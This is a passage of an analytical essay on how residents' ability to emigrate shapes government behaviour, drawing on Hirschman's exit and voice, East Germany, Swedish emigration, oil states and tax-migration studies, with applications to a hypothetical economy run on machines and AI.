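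Suppose Carr instead gets nearly all its revenue from a data centre, and its 700 households have no income to tax. The Leviathan hypothesis still applies, but to the data centre. Brülhart and Jametti's model has a single mobile tax base, which they call capital for simplicity but which could equally be labour. If the owner can move the computing to Birch, Carr's officials have to limit the tax on it and keep the electricity reliable, but they have no financial reason to treat the households well. Competition might even harm the households by reducing the revenue available for their benefits, and Fiva's result on social security is a reason to worry about this. If the data centre depends on a cheap source of power that exists only in Carr, it is immobile, like Brennan and Buchanan's oil beneath the rocks, and the officials can tax it heavily too.

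None of these studies offers direct evidence about a government that gets most of its revenue from machines. They measure taxes and spending, which would show whether competition protected the owners of data centres. Researchers would have to measure how the government treated people who paid it nothing to find out whether competition protected residents.

A national government could also tax the machines and share the money among towns. The towns would then live on grants, which Rodden associates with larger government. But a grant based on population can give a town a reason to want residents. If Carr received 3,000 a year for each household and spent 2,000 on it, the officials would lose 1,000 a year for each household that left, even though the household paid no tax. The tests of the Leviathan hypothesis do not show whether towns would treat people better under such a scheme. Moves between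 towns would also put no pressure on the national government, which would set the payment and could cut it.

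## How the chance to leave strengthens or weakens protest

A government that loses no money when residents leave may still face pressure from those who stay and complain. Hirschman's 1970 book is largely about how exit and voice affect each other, a question he came to through a case where the two worked badly together.

### The Nigerian railways

In the 1960s, the Nigerian state railways were losing freight to lorries. Even peanuts, a bulky crop grown about 800 miles from the ports, often went by road. The railways stayed bad despite the competition. Hirschman argued that losing customers hardly bothered the managers because they expected the national treasury to cover their losses. A public outcry would have bothered them, but the shippers who cared most about the service were the first to switch to lorries. Without lorries, those shippers would have had to fight for better trains.

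If the railways had depended on fares, losing customers might have been enough to alarm the managers. Hirschman saw a similar problem in state schools. The parents who care most about quality are the first to pay for a private school, and they would have been the most likely to improve the state school if they had stayed.

Carr, the town funded by a data centre, resembles the railways because its officials lose nothing when a household moves to Birch. The first to move probably include the people who would have organised a petition. Those who stay are then worse off than if nobody had been able to leave.

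Loyalty can slow this loss. A shipper attached to the railways, or a resident attached to her town, stays and complains after others have left. But officials can safely ignore someone who will never leave. Hirschman thought voice was most effective when members could leave but were reluctant to.

His book therefore supports two predictions. If people complain only when they have no alternative, voice should be strongest where nobody can leave and weaken with every new way out. But if officials ignore people who can't leave, those people have no reason to complain, and a first way out should increase voice. Voice would decline only later, as leaving gets easier.

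### Letting the critics go

Some rulers have let discontented people emigrate so that they do not cause trouble at home. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. Neighbouring countries readily granted asylum, and he suggested that this generosity could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

When protest has no practical chance of working, departures do not deprive a community of a voice it could have used, and only the escape effect matters. Heins (2020) traces Hirschman's interest in the subject to his flight from Germany after Hitler took power. Most young Jews emigrated, as he did, and he later wrote that they had left a badly weakened community behind. He suspected that his book came from "a carefully repressed sense of guilt", but he also thought that Jews in Germany no longer had a practical chance of effective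 voice, whether they left or stayed.

Emigration can also make protest stronger. An employer or official who knows that people can leave has a reason to listen to them before they go. When many people leave at once, those who remain learn how widespread the discontent is, which they may not have known if everyone was afraid to speak. Emigrants may also send home ideas about how a government ought to behave, and money that makes their families less dependent on a local boss for work or credit, although the money can also make a bad government easier to put up with.

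### East Germany in 1989

For most of its forty years, East Germany seemed to confirm the view that the chance to leave weakens protest. Its opposition was weaker than Poland's. West Germany treated East Germans as its own citizens, and people unhappy enough to organise an opposition often tried to get there instead. Hirschman compared this to hydraulics, with discontent as a pressure that escapes through either departure or protest. Even after the Berlin Wall had closed the main way out, West Germany paid for the release of political prisoners, which removed many of the opposition's likely leaders.

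In East Germany in 1989, exit and voice grew together. Hungary opened its border with Austria that summer, and East Germans began to leave through it in large numbers. Others crowded into West German embassies. Protesters in Leipzig demonstrated on 13 consecutive Mondays, starting on 25 September. In a review of research on the protests, Lohmann puts the largest turnout, on 6 November, at more than 300,000. The Wall fell a few days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

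Hirschman revised his theory in a 1993 essay on these events. He had treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but here the departures had helped to set off the protests. They showed that the government could no longer control its border. Loyalty had kept other people at home, but seeing friends and colleagues leave upset them and gave them a reason to speak out. Some of the early demonstrators chanted "We want out". Others answered "We're staying here", demanding that the country change.

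Families who camped in embassy gardens in front of television cameras were both escaping East Germany and protesting against it. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving together is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule.

Pfaff (2006) argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that emigration helps protest only up to a point. At first, departures encourage protest by showing people that others share their discontent. Beyond a certain level, emigration weakens protest because it removes too many potential protesters, along with the friendships through which protesters recruit each other.

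A made-up example shows why protest might rise and then fall. Suppose a town has 1,000 critics of the government, and each critic who stays joins a protest with a probability equal to the share who have left. If *x* is that share, the expected number of protesters is

1,000 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

When 100 critics have left, 90 of the remaining 900 protest. When 500 have left, 250 protest. When 900 have left, almost all of the remaining 100 protest, but that is only 90 people. If the organisers leave first, the protest will peak sooner and at a smaller size.

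East Germany's situation was very different from that of most countries people emigrate from. Its citizens could move to a larger, richer and freer state that shared their language and gave them citizenship on arrival. Poland would have remained a distinct nation without its communist government, but East Germany had little reason to exist apart from its political system, so mass emigration threatened the state itself. The Soviet Union had also stopped using force to keep allied governments in power.

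### Sweden and the way to America

Sweden's emigration was slower and larger. About 1.3 million people, equal to a quarter of the average population, left between 1860 and 1920, most of them for the United States. In the same period, Swedes founded the trade unions and the Social Democratic Party that dominated the country's politics in the twentieth century. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2019) examined whether emigration helped produce this labor movement.

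A simple comparison of places with high and low emigration could mislead, because a harsh landowner might both drive people out and prevent them from forming a union. Karadja and Prawitz needed a cause of emigration that had no other connection with local politics. They found one in the frosts of 1864 to 1867, which ruined harvests in the growing season. People hit by frost were more likely to emigrate if they lived near Gothenburg or Malmö, the ports that handled over 95% of the traffic. The equation for emigration was, in outline,

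emigration = *a* × frost + *b* × distance to port + *c* × (frost × distance to port) + other influences

Frost could affect politics directly by making people poor, and living near a port could also have a direct effect. Karadja and Prawitz therefore controlled for both and used only the emigration predicted by the combination of the two. The early difference in emigration lasted for decades because emigrants wrote home and sent relatives prepaid tickets, which up to half of later travellers used.

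*Exit, Voice and Political Change*, an earlier draft by Karadja and Prawitz (2016), gives estimates based on records of 1.1 million emigrants. Emigration made no clear difference to membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party in the early 1890s, but from 1900 municipalities that had lost more people to emigration had more members. According to the draft, doubling emigration over 30 years raised membership by 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality into the top tenth. The equation uses the logarithm of emigration, however, so an exact doubling seems to imply about 1.6 points. Ten per cent more emigration raised the left's share of the vote between 1911 and 1921 by 1.2 to 1.4 points. More workers also joined the general strike of 1909 where emigration had been higher. The effect on left-wing voting persists today at about half its original size, according to a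 summary on a World Bank blog.

Municipalities with more emigration also spent more per head on welfare, even before 1919, while rich residents could still have up to 40 votes each in local elections. Poorer residents could not have outvoted them, so Karadja and Prawitz interpret the spending as a concession by local elites.

Their main explanation is bargaining power. A union member risked dismissal, eviction and blacklisting, and having relatives to join in America made those risks easier to bear. In 1906, the main employer in the town of Ljusne, who owned all the buildings and banned political organising, dismissed leading Social Democrats and threatened others with eviction. More than a hundred workers left for the United States. One activist later recalled that there had been "only two places for us in the world then, Ljusne or America". National press coverage badly damaged the owner's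 reputation. When the plant closed the next year, the company announced pensions for its older workers.

Ideas from America seem to have mattered less. Free churches and temperance lodges were strongly influenced by America, so if emigrants' letters had changed attitudes at home, both should have grown where emigration was high. Karadja and Prawitz found no such growth. They cite studies of other countries where ideas may have mattered more. In one, from Cape Verde, households with more experience of migration demanded better government. Uppsala University's summary of the Swedish research, *Emigration also affects those who stay behind*, presents bargaining power as one possible explanation.

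### The dispute over the Swedish estimates

The statistical result may not hold. Pettersson-Lidbom (2020), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a comment on the study, objected that about 30% of Swedish emigrants were missing from the data. Missing records distort the result most if they are more common in some kinds of place than in others, because a gap in the archives can then look like an effect of emigration. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, replied that the test he proposed for this bias contradicted his own argument.

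Pettersson-Lidbom kept to his conclusion. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), a later version of his comment, adds that the study failed to control for people who moved within Sweden, and reports that correcting any one of the problems makes the relationship disappear. The comment has since appeared in a replication journal. Its abstract, in Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), also objects to the choice of control variables and to how the study calculated its statistical uncertainty.

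This dispute leaves the size of the Swedish effect, and even its existence, uncertain. What Swedish elites said and did is better evidence that emigration worried them. Members of parliament proposed measures against it as early as 1869. Landowners complained of a labour shortage, and others feared that the army would lose recruits. In parliament in 1904, the minister of agriculture discussed how much land the state should help poor farmers to buy. A plot big enough to live on might keep a family in Sweden, but a smaller one would also oblige the family to keep working for others. In 1913, a government commission on emigration published a 21-volume report recommending political reforms to improve ordinary people's lives instead of restrictions on leaving.

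### Why the cases differ

Once the Nigerian shippers had found a lorry, they had no further reason to complain. The Swedish emigrants' letters and tickets gave the people at home a way to follow, so each departure made the next threat to leave more credible. In East Germany, the departures were so sudden and visible that everyone could see how unpopular the government was.

Leavers do less damage to voice if they can still take part from abroad. An emigrant who keeps her vote or sends money to an opposition party keeps her influence. Billionaires can do this on a much larger scale by moving their money out of a country while paying for campaigns inside it. The Nigerian shippers had no comparable reason to stay interested in the railways after they stopped using them.

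Swedish workers also supplied labour their employers needed. Suppose a sawmill worker produces goods worth 1,000 a year and earns 600. If she emigrates and nobody can replace her, the owner loses 400 a year. A hundred such workers can threaten him with a loss of 40,000, so he will recognise their union if doing so costs him 25,000. If twenty of them have already gone to America, he has fewer people to hire from, and the remaining eighty can ask for more.

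Now suppose a machine can do each worker's job equally well for 600 a year. She may still earn 600 while she stays, as Restrepo's model allows, but the owner loses nothing if she leaves. The departure of the other twenty doesn't help her either, because he can replace them with machines. Her threat to leave is also less believable than before, because American employers can buy the same machines. A cousin in Minnesota could still send her a ticket, but only if he had income other than wages, and she would also need such income when she arrived.

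The Swedish state feared losing farm labour and conscripts, but it would likewise need neither if machines farmed and fought. Gunnar Myrdal observed in 1944 that the departure of many Black workers was one of the surest ways to make white Southerners in the United States treat those who remained more considerately. That pressure, too, depended largely on employers wanting the workers back.

Departures also help protest in some ways that do not depend on the value of labour. People who saw a crowd at the border would still learn that their neighbours were unhappy, and emigrants could still send home ideas. But a signal of discontent only brings people together, without giving them anything to withhold from the state. Formal models of exit and voice suggest that a state responds to protest only if it needs something from the citizens who might leave.

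Automation would also make it easier for a government to weaken protest by letting its critics emigrate. Before the Berlin Wall was built, East Germany could not let its critics leave without also losing doctors, engineers and skilled workers it badly needed. A dictatorship with an automated economy could open the border to anyone who complained without losing any output.

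## When a government gains nothing from its residents

A dictatorship that lets its critics emigrate may do more than keep up its output. If it was supporting them, it also saves money. Whether a government loses or gains when someone leaves depends on her net contribution, and her threat to leave puts pressure on it only if

*T* + *V* > *C*

where *T* is the tax she pays, *V* is any other value she has for the people in power, and *C* is what the government could stop spending if she left. A navy costs as much after her departure as before, so *C* leaves it out, and someone who pays less than an equal share of all public spending may still be worth keeping. The condition is only a minimum, since the loss must also outweigh what officials gain from a bad policy.

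Suppose two states have a million adults each. One is funded by taxes on wages. The other taxes machines and pays every adult an unconditional basic income of 20,000 a year. People there live on this payment, and a 15% tax on what they buy returns 3,000 of it to the state. For now, let *V* be zero in both.

| Per resident, per year | State that taxes wages | State that taxes machines |
|---|---|---|
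| Tax she pays | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Basic income she receives | 0 | 20,000 |
| Services the state could stop providing | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Net contribution | 6,000 | −22,000 |
| Effect on the budget if 100,000 people leave | loses 600 million | saves 2.2 billion |

The second state collects the same tax from its machines no matter how many people leave. If it shared the 2.2 billion among the 900,000 who remained, each would receive about 2,400 more a year. Even a government that served its voters would then have little reason to mind the departures, because the voters who stayed would be richer.

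A basic income of 30,000 lowers a resident's net contribution to −30,500, which makes the threat to leave even weaker. The people whom a government supports best therefore have the least leverage over it.

No adjustment of tax rates on wages would rescue the second state's interest in its workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood a formula for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

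(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* reflects how much taxable income shrinks when the government taxes work. If *ε* is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and just under 1% when capital receives 99%.

### A game of exit and voice

Residents could also complain, and Hirschman thought that the possibility of leaving might strengthen their complaints. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) used a game between a government and one citizen to work out when it does. The game begins just after the government has taken something from her, such as money or a civil right. They give what was taken a value of 1.

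After the government takes something from a resident, she can leave, complain or stay silent. If she complains, the government either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay. Complaining reduces her payoff by *c*. Leaving is worth *E* to her, while staying and bearing the loss is worth 0. The government gets an extra *L* if she stays.

| What happens | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
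|---|---|---|
| She leaves without complaining | *E* | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She complains and the government gives in | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She complains, is ignored and leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She complains, is ignored and stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

The solution comes from working backwards. Once the government has ignored her, she leaves if *E* is above 0 and otherwise stays. If the government expects her to stay, it gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and only *L* by giving in, so it ignores her. If it expects her to leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by giving in, so it gives in only if *L* is greater than 1. She can foresee this, so she complains only if she has somewhere better to go and the government values her staying more than what it took. Even then, she leaves without complaining if *E* is greater than 1 − *c*, because leaving is better for her than complaining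 and getting her way.

Suppose the government in the state that taxes wages has taken 5,000 a year from her. Her net contribution is 6,000, so *L* is 1.2 and the government gives in if she can leave. If she contributed only 4,000, *L* would be 0.8 and the government would let her leave.

In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything from the citizen. It takes nothing if it depends on her and she could leave, so the citizens with the most power may never have to complain. Clark and colleagues also find that a citizen who can't leave may get her way by bluffing, provided the government depends on her and isn't sure she is trapped.

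They assume throughout that *L* is positive. In the state that taxes machines, it would be −4.4 if money were all that counted. If the game is extended to that case, the government gains 1 by taking the 5,000 from a citizen who cannot leave. If she can leave, and does, it gains 5.4, because it also stops supporting her. Her ability to leave therefore gives the government an additional reason to mistreat her. She may still be glad to have somewhere to go, but only the escape effect protects her.

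However, Clark and colleagues include political support as well as money in *L*, and they define exit so broadly that it includes voting for another party. A citizen who costs the treasury 22,000 a year can therefore still make a government give in before a close election. Her vote is more useful if she stays in the country, because many emigrants cannot vote at all.

Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that the game leaves out the hard part of politics, which is getting people to act together. He argues that people organise more readily when they cannot leave. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, people can't do without water or quickly move somewhere cheaper, so even those who have never protested may do so. A ruler who doesn't know how much people will bear can watch for early signs of protest and back down long before a revolt. Schoppa therefore expects governments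 to respond well when leaving is very easy or nearly impossible, but badly in between, when leaving is too hard for most people but easy enough that some of the discontented leave instead of protesting.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that voice always depends on exit. But one of Schoppa's examples would not apply in an automated economy. He cites research by Ahmed and Stasavage, which found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where they could not easily judge how much tax farmers could pay. Those rulers had a reason to listen, because a ruined farmer would pay nothing the following year. A government that got its revenue from machines would lose none of it by misjudging how its residents were doing, though it would still have reason to listen if it feared a revolt or an election.

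### The evidence from oil

Rentier states are the closest existing parallel to a state funded by machines, since an oil field earns a lot of money but employs few people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to test whether income from fuel exports makes governments less democratic. He related each state's 0–10 democracy score to its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's previous score.

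A state with oil exports worth about 45% of GDP, such as Kuwait or Nigeria, scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm products did not. This fits the idea that a state's dependence on its residents matters, because farming employs more people and less of the money goes straight to the state.

Ross also looked for the mechanism. States that raised more of their revenue through personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so the lack of taxes may explain part of the effect, though apparently not most of it. Higher government spending was associated with less democracy, as expected if rulers were buying off discontent. The evidence on taxes is rather fragile. Their effect faded within two or three years, and Ross quotes the Middle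 East scholar John Waterbury, who saw little sign that taxation there had ever led people to demand democracy, although it had led to revolts.

A more serious problem is that when Ross used a method that compares each country with itself over time, a result reported in a footnote, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Oil states may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this objection in 2011, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Latin America also fits the theory poorly. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their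 neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect depends on whether the money reaches the government, as the net-contribution condition would also suggest. The dispute is still a reason not to treat the rentier state as a reliable forecast. These studies are also about democracy, and none measured whether governments made concessions when people threatened to leave.

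### Four kinds of rentier

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies typically get free schooling and health care, many have comfortable government jobs, and most pay no income tax. Ross cites studies in which oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants they had once relied on, and in which Saudi spending programmes reduced the pressure for democracy. A Gulf citizen can live well even if she costs the state far more than she pays it. Foreigners, who do much of the work and form a large majority in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, get much less from the state, even though these economies could not run without them. An employer can replace one foreign worker with another, and the state can deport any who cause trouble.

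Economic value therefore does not explain who gets generous treatment in the Gulf. Political danger probably explains more, because a ruling family has more to fear from discontented citizens than from foreigners on temporary visas. This is mildly encouraging for people in an automated economy, who might receive a comfortable income without producing anything. But the rulers would be paying to avoid trouble, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict unrest and stop it before it can exert any pressure, which would let rulers keep the peace while spending less.

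Norway has oil and remains a democracy. Clark and colleagues argue that this is because its democratic institutions were already firmly established when the oil money arrived, and voters could oversee how the government spent it. Today's rich democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before machine income arrived. However, Norway still taxes its residents' work heavily, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the government no longer depended on that revenue.

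In Ross's estimates, a new oil field lowers the predicted democracy score less in a rich country than in a poor one, because it makes up a smaller share of the economy. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a field producing $10 billion a year makes up about 38% of the economy and lowers the score by 0.93. With an average income of $8,000, the same field makes up about 6% of the economy and lowers the score by 0.16. This offers rich countries little reassurance about full automation, since machines would produce nearly everything however rich the country was.

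Venezuela shows how many people a government can lose without falling. More than seven million, roughly a quarter of the population, left in the decade after 2014, and Nicolás Maduro stayed in power throughout. The emigrants no longer needed subsidised food, and very few of them were able to vote in the 2024 election. The government relaxed price and currency controls from about 2019, but probably more because of hyperinflation and American sanctions than because of emigration. Venezuela is an imperfect test because oil production collapsed in the same years, partly through the loss of skilled workers, whom even a rentier state needs.

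In Cuba, the government influenced who left. In April 1980, after about 10,000 people crowded into the grounds of the Peruvian embassy in Havana, Fidel Castro opened the port of Mariel to Cubans whose relatives in the United States would fetch them by boat. About 125,000 people had left by the autumn. Most were ordinary working people, but officials also put prisoners and psychiatric patients, who had cost the state money, on the boats. Cuba was not an oil state, though it received large Soviet subsidies. While it received them, it mostly made leaving difficult, which suggests that it usually wanted to keep its workers. But Castro used the boatlift to get rid of some people for whom *C* was greater than *T* + *V*.

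### Why a government might keep people who cost it money

Rich countries already support many disabled and destitute people who bring in little money, as well as pensioners. Trammell and Ho (2026) make this point in *Controlling the capital after AGI* to counter the fear that governments would abandon their citizens after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI and robots able to replace human labour generally. They explain how this support could continue even if the recipients had no leverage. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect act against him by funding the courts that make him pay. Each of them keeps paying his own taxes because the courts would otherwise pursue him too.

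This is a good reason to doubt that support must end when labour loses its value. But it does not give recipients control over that support, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge that one might want a stronger guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy. It also does not make a threat to leave more effective, because if a pensioner gives up her claim to support and moves abroad, the taxpayers who funded it are better off.

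For exit to exert pressure, *V* must exceed the cost of supporting her, which is 22,000 a year in the example. Several things could contribute to *V*.

A resident might be worth keeping as a soldier, but full automation removes most of her military value. Her vote gives the government a reason to keep her only if she supports it.

A resident is also a consumer, and a government could tax what she consumes. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text or other data that an AI model processes. Governments would collect it where people use the model and only on final consumption, so a resident who left would take some of the tax base with her. But if she lives on a basic income, the government is taxing money it paid her. At a rate of 15%, it gets back 3,000 of the 20,000 it paid out, and at 50% it would get back 10,000. It gains from keeping her as a consumer only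 if she spends enough money from other sources, such as dividends or a foreign pension.

Prestige may matter more, because crowds at an embassy embarrass a government whether or not it needed their labour. A ruler who wants the world to admire his country may improve conditions to avoid that embarrassment. This pressure works best when many people leave at once in front of cameras. But a ruler can also protect his reputation in easier ways, such as calling the emigrants traitors or keeping journalists away from the border.

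Finally, rulers may care about people. Hirschman mostly had in mind an organisation that gets worse by accident and would fix the problem if it noticed, whereas in Clark and colleagues' account the government does the harm on purpose. Under a well-meaning government, departures remain useful as information even when they save money. If everyone on disability benefits is leaving one province, a decent minister will want to know why, rather than just noting the savings as an indifferent one would.

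### Attaching money to each resident

A grant for each household could give a town such as Carr a reason to keep its residents, and the same idea might work for national governments. Some outside body would pay each government a fixed sum for every resident and stop paying when that person moves. Calling this sum *P*, the condition becomes

*P* + *T* + *V* > *C*

If *P* were 30,000, the state that taxes machines would gain 8,000 a year from each resident instead of losing 22,000, and it would lose 800 million a year if 100,000 people left.

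School vouchers work in much the same way. The economist Milton Friedman proposed letting parents take public money to a school of their choice, so that a child whose parents aren't rich would still bring a school income. The political theorist Mark Warren has suggested extending such choices to other public services, and Robert Taylor has argued for helping poorer people choose among local governments. Warren and Taylor both want to give everyone the kind of exit the rich already have.

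The money has to come from outside the government whose behavior it is meant to improve, such as from a fund shared between countries. If a state paid itself 30,000 a year for each resident out of its own taxes on machines, it would save that sum when a resident left, so it would have no more reason to keep her than before. A shared fund would need 30 billion a year for a million adults, and in an automated economy most of that could come only from taxes on machines. Countries with many machines and few people would pay in more than they received, so they would do better by leaving the fund. Residents might instead own the money themselves, as income from assets they could take abroad, but a government would then gain from their presence only to the extent that it could tax them.

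Even with a reliable payer, governments might compete for residents without offering very good services. Suppose a government receives 30,000 per resident and spends 25,000, keeping 5,000. If it spent another 1,000 per resident on better clinics, its margin would fall by a fifth, and it would need 25% more residents to make up the loss. It might attract them if people could easily compare countries and move. But if most people had family nearby and only two or three countries would admit them, the government would keep more money by not improving the clinics.

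Schoppa has similar doubts about vouchers, because no hospital depends much on a single patient, especially if another takes her place, and most people have only a few hospitals or schools within reach. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a supermarket doesn't depend on a single shopper either, and its managers still worry when many leave. The limited choice nearby is harder to answer. A 2006 study of Chile, which introduced vouchers nationwide in 1981, by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola found no evidence that school choice had raised average test scores, although many of the better public-school pupils had moved to private schools.

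Governments would also prefer some residents to others. With a flat payment of 30,000 per resident, a government would gain 15,000 from a healthy adult who costs 15,000 and lose 30,000 on a disabled adult who costs 60,000. It could therefore make money by attracting the first and save money by neglecting the second until she left. Larger payments for people with greater needs would reduce this incentive, but someone would have to estimate those needs, and governments would have a reason to exaggerate them.

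A government that lived on such payments would also have a new motive to stop people from leaving, as East Germany did when it needed its workers. If each resident brought in 8,000 a year, trapping 100,000 people who wanted to leave would preserve 800 million a year in payments without the government having to improve anything. The fund could remove this motive by refusing to pay for residents who were not free to leave.

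## Who moves for lower taxes and easier rules

A threat to leave worries a government only if enough people would carry it out. Economists have tried to measure how many would, mostly by tracking where people with high incomes move when taxes change. They focus on high earners because treasuries care about them, and on taxes because tax rates are easier to compare than courts or schools. Researchers know much less about who moves for honest officials or lighter regulation.

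### Measuring the response

The usual measure is the elasticity of the number of residents to the share of income they keep:

elasticity = percentage change in the number of residents / percentage change in the share of income they keep

Suppose a country raises its tax on high earners from 40% of their income to 46%. They now keep 54% instead of 60%, which is 10% less. Their number falls by 16% if their elasticity is 1.6, but by only 0.2% if it is 0.02.

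Now suppose the country has 2,000 high earners from abroad, with an elasticity of 1.6, and 98,000 who are citizens, with an elasticity of 0.02. It loses 320 foreigners and 196 citizens because of the tax rise, together about 0.5% of its high earners, so the elasticity for the whole group is only about 0.05.

A higher rate brings in more from everyone who stays and loses all the tax of everyone who goes. If people respond only by moving, the rate that raises the most money is

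1 / (1 + *e*)

where *e* is the elasticity. This gives 38% for the foreigners and 95% for the whole group. People also respond by working less or hiding income, so no sensible treasury would aim for 95%. But the calculation shows how little the fear of departures limits what a government can take from its citizens, and why it might offer foreigners a lower rate.

### Foreigners move and citizens mostly stay

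Some of the clearest evidence that people move for lower taxes comes from Denmark. *Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) describes the Danish scheme in a review of the dozen or so studies that measure such moves directly. From June 1991, foreign workers who earned above a threshold that put them in roughly the top 1% could pay a flat income tax of 30% for up to three years, instead of the ordinary top rate of 68%. In the ten years before the reform, the number of foreigners above the threshold moved in step with the number just below it. Afterwards it more than doubled relative to the number below, which implies an elasticity of about 1.6.

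Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years could also claim the lower rate, but it hardly changed the number of high-earning Danes in the country. Other studies in the review show a similar gap between how outsiders (foreigners or, within the United States, people from another state) and locals respond to taxes.

| People studied | Elasticity for outsiders | Elasticity for locals |
|---|---|---|
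| High earners in Denmark | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Top footballers in 14 European countries | 1 | 0.15 |
| Top 1% of inventors in eight OECD countries | 1 | 0.03 |
| Inventors in US states over the twentieth century | 1.23 | 0.11 |

Part of this gap comes from the different sizes of the two groups. If a country has 1,000 high-earning foreigners, 500 more increase their number by 50%, while 500 returning citizens add only 0.5% to a group of 100,000. The high figures also mostly reflect foreigners' decisions about whether to come, so they are stronger evidence that low taxes attract mobile people than that residents will leave a country that treats them badly.

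Even among foreigners, the response to the lower tax varied a great deal by occupation. The number of high-earning foreigners in Denmark rose more than fivefold in sports and entertainment and less than twofold in other industries. Footballers can do the same job almost anywhere and are not tied to one employer for long. But their numbers began to climb quickly only after about four years, partly because football regulations limited moves until 1995.

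Taxes also matter less than the other things a country offers. Kleven and colleagues compared the United States and 25 European countries between 2009 and 2015 and found no sign that countries with lower top tax rates had more high-earning foreigners. In Belgium, the top rate, including social security and consumption taxes, was 75%, and foreigners with earnings in the top 5% made up 0.3% of the population. In Bulgaria, the figures were 25% and 0.01%.

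### Moves within a country

The evidence is mixed on whether elasticities are higher within countries than between them. One would expect them to be, because someone who moves from California to Texas needs no visa or new language. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson followed star scientists, the top 5% of inventors by patents, across US states from 1977 to 2010 and estimated an elasticity of 1.8 for personal income tax. Cristobal Young and colleagues estimated 0.1 for American millionaires in general. At that elasticity, a tax rise that reduced what millionaires keep by a tenth would drive out 1% of them.

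Both results can be right. A scientist's skills are valuable to laboratories in many states. Moretti and Wilson also found that scientists responded to corporate taxes, so in some cases the employer may have been choosing the state. Many millionaires have clients or a business where they live, and a lawyer who is well known in Chicago would have to build a new reputation in Dallas.

It is also easier to leave a small jurisdiction than a large one, so an elasticity measured in a Swiss canton, such as the 2 for rich taxpayers in Obwalden, is a poor guide to the United States. Kleven and colleagues note that most of the large estimates come from small jurisdictions, and they suggest that this also helps explain why tax havens tend to be small.

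### Owners of wealth

If machines did most of the work, governments would fear losing the taxpayers who own assets. Studies of wealth taxes are therefore a better guide to an automated economy than studies of footballers, though there are fewer wealth tax studies.

Until 2007, Sweden taxed household wealth above a threshold at 1.5% a year. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) uses the tax's unexpected repeal to compare the richest 2% of households, who had been fully liable, with households too poor to owe it. Repeal made wealthy people 30% less likely to leave, but few had been leaving, so the effect on their number was small. An extra percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. Two earlier Danish reforms gave similar results.

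This figure is comparable with the others only once the tax is expressed as a share of the owner's return. If wealth earns 5% a year, a 1% wealth tax takes a fifth of that return. A 2% loss of owners in response to a 20% cut in their after-tax return is an elasticity of about 0.1, the same as for American millionaires.

A country can lose more than tax revenue when a business owner leaves. Employment in the businesses of Swedish entrepreneurs who emigrated fell by 33%, mainly because some firms closed. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45% of the closed businesses, and most employees soon recovered. Across the whole economy, an extra percentage point of wealth tax reduced employment by 0.02% through migration. Migration cost the treasury 22 cents of each additional dollar the tax raised, and lower saving, avoidance and evasion cost it 54 cents.

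A more recent Norwegian tax rise had a sharper effect. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) found that the share of affected households leaving Norway rose from 0.2% a year to more than 2% in the year of the reform, and that 40% of the households that left owned firms. Some households may have brought forward moves they already planned, in which case the rate would fall again. If it stayed at 2%, Norway would lose almost a fifth of the affected households in ten years.

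Rich people can often escape a tax without moving. *Money Moves*, a law review article that argues for state wealth taxes, concludes that relatively few wealthy Americans move because of state taxes, but that they readily shift their taxable income. The baseball player Shohei Ohtani deferred most of his $700 million from the Los Angeles Dodgers for years, presumably until after he has left California. The scholars who wrote the article have helped to draft wealth-tax bills, so they have a stake in the claim that the rich stay put, but the Scandinavian estimates also support it.

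### Britain's non-doms

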